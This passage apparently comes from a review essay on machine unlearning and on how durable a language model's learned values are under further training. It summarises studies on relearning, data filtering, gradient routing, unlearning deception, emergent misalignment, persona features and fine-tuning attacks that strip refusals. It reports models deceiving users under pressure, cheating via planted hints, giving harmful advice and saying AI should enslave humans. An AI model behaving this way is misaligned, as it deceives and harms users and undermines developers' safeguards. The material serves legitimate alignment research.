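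Researchers can also look for where in a model unlearning acts. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026), models unlearned facts in one language and then answered questions in others. The unlearning mostly affected later layers and left the languages' shared representations largely intact. Steering the activations along a single direction recovered 50 per cent of the unlearned knowledge in a Qwen model and 90 per cent in a Gemma model.

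Relearning tests measure how quickly unlearned knowledge returns with further training. Retraining a model on the forgotten facts proves little, because the training may teach them again. A better test is to retrain the model on something else and check whether the forgotten facts come back. Another is to compare the unlearned model with one that never learned the facts.

### Recovering facts by retraining on other facts

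Deeb and Roger made Llama 3 unlearn five groups of 157 facts, such as the years of events in the twentieth century. They then retrained it on four groups and tested it on the fifth. They had chosen facts that can't be inferred from one another, so any improvement on the fifth group had to come from information still in the weights.

They measured success by the recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

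For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with all three methods tested: gradient difference, RMU and training on false answers. On questions with four options, a model that had lost all of this knowledge would still get 25 per cent right by guessing, but that would be a recovery rate of only 33 per cent if the original model scored 75 per cent.

The results were different for invented birthdays added by fine-tuning. RMU still mostly hid them, but with the other two methods the recovery rate was below 35 per cent, close to chance. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to reverse. This could matter for values that developers instil by fine-tuning, but one list of birthdays is weak evidence about conduct. The test also requires independent facts, so it doesn't suit a skill such as programming.

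### Comparison with models that never learned

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both models on Korean, the originally bilingual one learned it much faster. Two models can therefore give nearly the same answers while their weights contain different information.

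*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) reports a similar difference in models that predict chess moves. Some models had never been trained to respond to check. Others had learned the skill and then lost it, either through unlearning or because the researchers stopped training them on it. When the models started from equal performance, those that had never been taught the skill needed 5 to 20 times as much training to reach a set level as those that had lost it.

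Marosi and Antal also continued training without any examples of responses to check. Within 12 steps, models that had unlearned the skill by gradient ascent again strongly preferred legal escapes to moves that left the king in danger. The never-taught models barely changed. This is good evidence that gradient ascent had suppressed the skill rather than removed it, because 12 steps of this training could hardly have taught it from nothing. Having once learned a skill helped less in ordinary text, where never-taught models needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as much training as unlearned models to match verbs to their subjects. But unlearning had not reduced that skill to the never-taught level.

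These results make it harder to refute the prediction that a model's knowledge of norms outlasts its good conduct. If an altered model began to say that cheating customers was fine, it might have lost its moral knowledge, or it might still contain that knowledge but no longer express it. Only something like a relearning test could distinguish the two cases.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can try to keep knowledge out of a model by never training on it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology related to biological weapons. Their software flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The stricter version discarded every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. In the milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back.

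The resulting models, with 6.9 billion weights, did about as well as an unfiltered model on tests unrelated to biology. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject, whereas several hundred steps or fewer can usually undo safeguards that developers add after training. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training. The larger drawback is that developers have to choose what to filter out before pretraining and can't apply the method to an existing model.

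Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models could use it. None of the defences they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages.

Restoring the missing knowledge may also take less training than *Deep Ignorance* suggests. Marosi and Antal calculate that the fine-tuning in that paper used only 0.055 per cent as much text as pretraining had. They trained a seven-billion-weight model after removing 97 per cent of the documents about Rust, a programming language, from its training text. At first, 18 per cent of the Rust programs it wrote compiled, compared with 45 per cent for an unfiltered model. After they restored the documents to its training text, it closed half the gap with the unfiltered model in predicting Rust terms. This took 2.1 per cent of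 the training the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

A model can learn much of a skill even when examples of it are filtered out of its training data. Some of Marosi and Antal's chess models were trained only on games without checks. When a king came under attack for the first time, these models ranked the move the player made above all other legal replies in 65 to 68 per cent of games, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for fully trained models. Marosi and Antal conclude that filtering delays an ability, and that the ability becomes easier to add as the model improves in general. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much training, but they think an attacker might struggle to find good data on a dangerous subject.

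### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

With gradient routing, developers choose where a model will store a subject, so that they can delete it later. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the method, which uses masks to control which weights each piece of training text can change. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested an improved version on a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia:

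1. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology, including one of its 32 attention heads.
2. When the model trained on articles labelled as biology, only the reserved weights could change.
3. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off, so that the model learned to manage without them.
4. The remaining articles could change any weight.
5. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

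They then fine-tuned the model on a mixture of biology and other text until its predictions about biology were as good as those of a model that had lost nothing.

| How the model had lost biology | Steps to regain it |
|---|---|
| RMU after training | 50 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 |
| Filtering out related subjects as well | 350 |
| Gradient routing | 350 |

Gradient routing has an advantage over filtering when some articles are mislabelled. Once the model starts storing a subject in the reserved weights, unlabelled text on that subject also mostly changes those weights. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on English and Spanish text, including 144 million unlabelled Spanish words or word pieces. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on about one million.

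The method made training on general knowledge about 5 per cent less efficient, and like filtering, it requires a decision before pretraining. Shilov and colleagues tested only small models and measured prediction error, not performance on real tasks. They expect a model could still use deleted information if someone put it in the prompt.

Because this method deliberately localizes knowledge, it shows that a network can store what it learns about a subject in a small, removable part, but not that networks do so without this intervention.

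### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Distillation trains one model, the student, to copy the outputs of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues first made a teacher unlearn an ability, then trained a student with random weights to copy it. The student learned the abilities that appeared in the teacher's outputs, but not the one that unlearning had suppressed. In some cases it relearned that ability almost as slowly as a model trained on data perfectly filtered to exclude it.

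Training a student from nothing is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They calculated the damaged weights by the formula

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random numbers.

Here α sets how much of the old model to erase, and β sets the size of the random numbers. More damage made relearning slower but also made the repair take longer. At its strongest, the method was as robust as retraining on filtered data, used 60 to 80 per cent as much computation, and required labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data.

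It worked less well on Gemma 2, an existing model with two billion weights. The model's scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by about 5 per cent on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between forgetting and general ability. Lee and colleagues think the repair used too little text.

Distillation may be less suitable for removing a disposition, because students can pick up a teacher's preferences from text that doesn't appear to express them. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) finds that this can happen even when teacher and student differ in starting weights, training text, size and architecture. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), students could describe quirks that researchers had planted in their teachers. Those quirks were active in the teachers, whereas Lee's teachers had stopped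 showing the unwanted ability, so these experiments don't settle whether a student would also pick up a disposition its teacher has unlearned.

### Unlearning a disposition

A disposition is harder to define as a target than a fact, and filtering training data seems to work less well for dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which removing toxic or harmful text sometimes made models easier to manipulate, even after safety training. A model may need some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for general tendencies, which a model can pick up from many kinds of text.

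In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) tried to remove deception from two models with 32 billion weights. The models answered questions correctly without pressure to give a false answer, but often agreed with a user's mistake if a developer instructed them to keep the user happy. The researchers wanted to stop such pressure from producing false answers while preserving the models' factual knowledge.

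The PACT method trains the model to note the pressure in its reasoning and then answer as it would have without that pressure. It also trains the model on harmless instructions so that it keeps following them. A program counted answers that repeated the user's false claim.

| | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.1% | 63.1% |
| After PACT | 2.9% | 6.8% |
| After ten more steps on deceptive answers | 59.3% | 78.6% |

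Ten training steps restored most of the deception in one model and raised it above its original level in the other. The disposition probably remained latent, because the same amount of training had much less effect on questions that the original models had answered honestly. But suppression can last under ordinary use. In the versions that Tang and Khanna tested, 100 steps of training on honest answers to related questions did not bring the deception back.

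Other training may suppress a disposition more durably. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, first trained models to cheat by following planted hints to wrong answers. Gradient ascent nearly eliminated cheating in a small Qwen model, but the model then answered fewer than 1 per cent of the hinted questions correctly. In the larger GPT-OSS-20B, most of the cheating remained after gradient ascent.

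He and colleagues did better by starting the model partway through a bad answer and rewarding it for recovering. They tested this on a version of GPT-OSS-20B that had begun giving harmful advice after fine-tuning on insecure code. The share of misaligned answers fell from 29.5 to about 1 per cent, and stayed below 2 per cent after 18,000 more examples of insecure code. With ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, it fell to 3.8 per cent but climbed back to 14.8 per cent. In the Qwen model, however, ordinary fine-tuning held up better after 2,000 new examples of cheating. Training can therefore make an unwanted disposition hard to bring back, but none of these results establishes that the disposition is gone.

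### Losing a wanted disposition by accident

Unlearning an unwanted disposition can remove a useful one that depends on the same cues. Before developing PACT, Tang and Khanna tried a simpler method that trained models to answer under pressure exactly as they had without it. Deception almost disappeared, and scores in mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed. But the models kept only 2 of 30 secrets users had asked them to keep, compared with 27 or 28 before, and often gave away a planned surprise. They also followed fewer harmless instructions from developers. The tests of deception and ability would not have revealed either change. The models had apparently learned to ignore the context that called for discretion as well as the context that encouraged lying.

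*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a study of values after unlearning. The researchers deliberately made models, including a Mistral model with seven billion weights, unlearn their refusals on one topic, then measured their refusals on others.

| | Original model | Cybersecurity refusals unlearned | General safety refusals unlearned |
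|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity refusals | 67% | 6% | 10% |
| General safety refusals | 94% | 64% | 37% |
| Refusals of biased requests | 97% | 95% | 40% |
| MMLU score | 59–60% | 59% | 58% |

Unlearning general safety refusals had much wider effects than unlearning cybersecurity refusals. Adding refusals on the other topics to the retain set fully restored cybersecurity refusals, but refusals of biased requests recovered only to 57 per cent.

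The researchers selected versions of the model whose scores on part of MMLU had fallen by less than 3 per cent, so the steady MMLU scores are weaker evidence than they seem that refusals are separable from ability. Refusals are also a narrow measure of values. Because the researchers set out to remove some refusals, the experiment can't show what happens to a model's values when someone tries to remove only facts.

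No published study seems to have measured a model's moral judgments or its treatment of people before and after it unlearned ordinary factual knowledge. Such a study could make a model forget facts about poisons, then check whether it still warned a user about a dangerous mixture and still refused to help someone harm a neighbour. A model that failed to give the warning might just no longer recognize the danger. But if it also became more willing to cheat a customer, which doesn't depend on knowledge of poisons, the unlearning would probably have damaged something more general.

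## How well a model's learned values survive further training

Most people who fine-tune a language model aren't trying to change its values. A company might train one on a few thousand customer enquiries so that it replies in the house style. If a model's good conduct is fragile, even training like this could damage it.

### Harmless training data

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 chat model on public collections of everyday requests with helpful answers. They compared how often the models gave harmful answers to harmful requests before and after a single pass through the data.

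| Model | Training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Training that changed the weights more at each step generally did more damage, but extra passes through the data did not necessarily increase it. Safeguards against malware and fraud failed more easily than most others. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained only helpful answers, so the models learned a habit of complying.

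Later models have the same weakness. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models with public weights, mostly from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. Fine-tuning on harmless data still made them more willing to help with harmful requests, and they lost little ability.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example begins to behave badly in general. This is a much broader change than a loss of refusals. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and adds several new ones.

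Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests, each answered only with insecure code and no warning to the user. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code on more than 80 per cent of new programming tasks. But it also recommended violence, praised Nazi ideology and said that AI should enslave humans. Across eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

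Three control experiments changed the training data to find out what caused this.

| Training data | Similar broad misalignment? |
|---|---|
| Insecure code in reply to ordinary requests | Yes |
| Secure code | No |
| Compliance with harmful requests | No |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for example to teach a class | No |

The last control is the most informative because its answers are identical to those in the original experiment. A customer who gets flawed code without asking for it has been deceived, but a teacher who requested it has not. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intention behind an answer matters more than its content.

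The models trained to comply with harmful requests stopped refusing them but did not show the same broad misalignment as the models trained on insecure code. Those models behaved badly in many settings but mostly still refused openly harmful requests. This double dissociation suggests that refusals and general good conduct depend on partly different things, so studies that measure only refusals could miss a serious change in either direction.

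More capable models were more susceptible. Misaligned answers were almost absent in weaker models such as GPT-4o mini but made up about half of those from GPT-4.1, the most recent model in the study. Other researchers found that the rate also rises with model size in most model families. This may be because stronger models are better at predicting what kind of author would write a bad answer, but these results don't establish that.

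Training on data other than code can also cause misalignment. Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then removed the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the sequences alone, which often included numbers such as 666 and 911. GPT-4o became misaligned, but mainly when the format of a question resembled the training examples. Models trained on insecure code also gave more misaligned answers when they had to answer in the form of code. The 20 per cent figure for GPT-4o therefore depends on the particular questions asked.

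### Persona features

It is strange that flawed code should lead a model to praise dictators. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that breaks a model's activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction along which researchers can steer the model. They went through four steps:

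1. They ran GPT-4o on the same questions before and after bad fine-tuning, and picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had increased most.
2. They steered the original model towards each of these features to see which ones produced misaligned answers.
3. They steered the misaligned models away from the most effective features to see whether their answers improved.
4. They looked up which texts activated those features most strongly.

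Wang and colleagues named the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona" because it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Steering towards it made ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other strong features were linked to sarcasm.

Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, including some bad ones. A villain is more likely than an honest assistant to give a customer flawed code, so an easy way to fit the training examples is to make the villain more active, which also brings out the villain's other habits. This would also explain the control in which users asked for insecure code, since an honest teacher's assistant might write that too.

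Several findings support the idea that the bad character is in the model before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, which gives a model no bad text to copy. Betley and colleagues produced it in a pretrained model that had never learned to act as an assistant. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

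The toxic persona doesn't explain all of the bad behaviour, though. Steering a model towards it led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, which other features controlled. Models trained on bad advice also misbehaved differently from models trained on bad code.

Wang and colleagues found that brief training on good examples could reverse most of a model's misalignment. After 35 training steps on about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1 per cent of the model's answers were still misaligned. After 35 steps on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, the figure was 0.5 per cent. Some other kinds of bad behaviour remained above their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

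A quick recovery may not last. When He and colleagues corrected a similarly misaligned model with ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, much of the misalignment returned after further training on insecure code.

### Training models on personality questionnaires

In March 2026, Lulla and colleagues asked whether narrow training could give a model the kind of bad character seen in people. They studied the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a calculating and manipulative attitude to other people).

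They first gave 318 people online questionnaires about these traits and about empathy. The participants also judged moral dilemmas and played games, including one in which lying earned them money at another person's expense. The researchers then fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Each training example paired a statement from a personality questionnaire with "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", whichever indicated more of the trait. The training set for Machiavellianism had only 36 statements, and a set combining all three traits had about 140.

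| Trained on | Machiavellianism (1–5) | Psychopathy (1–5) | Accepted harm that serves no greater good | Accepted harm that serves a greater good | Selfish lies (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 2.73 | 2.16 | 22.3% | 49.6% | 1.03 |
| Machiavellianism | 4.22 | 3.86 | 54.0% | 71.2% | 1.43 |
| Narcissism | 3.81 | 3.36 | 40.3% | 67.5% | 1.62 |
| Psychopathy | 3.96 | 3.58 | 50.2% | 70.6% | 1.53 |

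The test questionnaire shared no statements with the training sets, so the models had not just memorized answers. Half of the training answers were disagreements, so the models had not learned to agree with everything either. Training on the opposite answers lowered the scores for all three traits.

The models resemble people less closely in the details. Every version scored highest on Machiavellianism, even those trained on another trait, and the versions trained on Machiavellianism scored higher on psychopathy than those trained on psychopathy. This looks more like one general shift towards bad character than three distinct personalities.

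Lulla and colleagues point out that narcissistic models lied most, and that lying was also linked to narcissism in people. But their statistical model of narcissism in people predicted new participants' scores slightly less accurately than guessing the average would have, so there was little human pattern for the AI models to match. They also describe affective dissonance, such as enjoying someone else's pain, as the central link between the three traits, but a lack of sympathy ranked higher in their own analysis of the questionnaires.

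The models also differ from adults with vmPFC damage, who rejected harm that served no greater good as firmly as healthy people did. The trained models accepted such harm about twice as often as they had before training. They had also learned to give very short answers, which made them less useful for other tasks. The study is therefore poor evidence that a model's values can change while its abilities stay the same.

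### Losing tissue and changing character

If the persona explanation is right, emergent misalignment is quite unlike EVR's loss of brain tissue, because fine-tuning on insecure code seems to bring out a bad character that the model already had. The good character remains accessible enough for 120 examples to bring it back.

A closer human parallel is the schoolteacher whose tumour may have released urges he already had. But the tumour physically disturbed his brain, whereas the models changed by learning from examples.

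A model's good conduct can be more fragile than a person's, but also easier to restore. Half of the Iowa patients had no marked personality change after a brain lesion, while training on a few thousand examples of bad code changed GPT-4o's answers to questions unrelated to code. But no one has found brief training that restores a vmPFC patient's concern for others.

The speed of a model's recovery is only indirect evidence that its good behavior survived. A stronger test would give the same 120 examples to a model that had never learned to behave well. If that model improved much more slowly, the misaligned model must have kept something from its earlier training.

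### Text about AI in early training

If fine-tuning can bring out characters from pretraining, better pretraining text might make good conduct last longer. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, that differed only in their training text about AI. The researchers wrote fictional news articles, stories and textbook passages in which AI systems faced difficult choices. These made up about 1 per cent of the training text for two of the models.

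Each question used to test the models offered one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, an AI designing its successor could make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. Only some of the questions covered the same situations as the added documents.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, same situations | Misaligned choices, other situations |
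|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Much of the benefit survived post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to act as an assistant. The researchers gave all four models the same post-training, then told them to be helpful, harmless and honest. Compared with the model trained on ordinary text, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option less often (9 per cent of the time against 34 per cent), but its average score on seven ability tests was about four percentage points lower.

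Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better after post-training than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice's team suggest that bad conduct may be easier to train out of a model that has learned what it looks like.

The researchers then trained the four models further on 1.9 million conversations of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. All four stayed about as aligned as they had been after post-training. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four became broadly misaligned, and no kind of pretraining gave consistent protection. Good pretraining seems to have made the models' conduct robust to harmless training but not to training on bad examples.

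These results come from two-option questions, which resemble EVR's interviews more than his daily life. The models were also too weak for the researchers to test them on long, realistic tasks.

### Whether models revert to their pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned conduct is unstable because pretraining uses so much more data. They call a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour "elasticity", and derive a rule for what happens when someone trains the model a little further:

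size of a data set × change in the model's fit to it ≈ the same for every data set.

Suppose a model learned from 1,000 billion words in pretraining and one billion in safety training. If further training worsens its fit to the pretraining text by 0.001 units, the rule predicts that its fit to the safety data will worsen by about one unit. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

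Their derivation assumes the model learned all the data at once, so it ignores the order of training. But order matters in practice. Tice's team found that adding documents near the end of pretraining changed the model's choices more than spreading about ten times as many throughout pretraining.

Ji and colleagues also ran two kinds of experiment on small models that are now old. In the first, they saved copies of a model at three points during fine-tuning. Training a later copy to imitate an earlier one was consistently easier than the reverse, though sometimes only slightly. In the second, they trained models on up to 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe answers started out safer, but their safety fell faster and they ended up less safe. The fall was initially steeper in larger models and those with more pretraining.

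The second result is surprising because you would expect more safety training to give more protection. But the unsafe answers taught the models the opposite of what they had learned before, so a fall in safety doesn't by itself prove that anything was pulling them back to their pretrained state. Harmless further training is a better test, and under it the models in *Alignment Pretraining* did not revert, while Qi's models became less safe. It isn't clear how general elasticity is, because the two studies measured different things and Qi's result could also come from a habit of complying.

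A more direct test would be to take a model that behaved well after pretraining, train it on bad examples until it became misaligned, and then train it on neutral text. If Ji and colleagues are right, the model should drift back towards behaving well.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, so some developers have tried to make safe behavior hard to remove. One method, TAR, simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during safety training and adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses harmful requests afterwards.

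Defences of this kind have done badly in later tests. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often report that their defences resist thousands of steps of harmful training, while outside testers have found that the best withstand only several hundred. Hossain's team tried many training settings for each attack and counted an attack as successful only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a difficult multiple-choice test. They made all 21 models harmful within this limit, including five with added defences. The TAR defence reduced the harm slightly, but the defended model had lost much of its general ability before the attack.

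This is strong evidence that refusals can be separated from the kind of ability that such tests measure. Not every attack leaves ability intact, though. The researchers searched for settings that did, and when they dropped that requirement, some models lost nearly all their accuracy.

### The comparison with age at injury

If models resembled people with early vmPFC damage, interfering with what they learn about norms would do more harm early in pretraining than later. No experiment here tested exactly this, but the timing results in *Alignment Pretraining* suggest the opposite. In models tested before post-training, documents added late had the largest effect, whether they described good or bad conduct. After post-training, the timing of the good documents made little difference. Models trained on them throughout pretraining made misaligned choices 13.2 per cent of the time, compared with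 15.2 per cent for models trained on them only at the end.

The comparison between early brain injury and early pretraining data fails because the injury lasts. The woman in Iowa who was run over at 15 months had a damaged brain during every later lesson about right and wrong. A model that reads a document early in pretraining can still learn from the billions of words that follow, and later text can outweigh that document. Tice's team also changed what the models read, whereas a lesion changes the brain that does the learning.

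A closer counterpart to childhood damage would be to disable part of a model early in pretraining and leave it disabled while the model learned everything else. The nearest experiment is Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's, in which models learned to refuse again without the neurons they had relied on. Most of the known patients with early frontal damage did not compensate in this way. But the models had learned to refuse before the researchers silenced any neurons, and their retraining gave them thorough practice at refusing.
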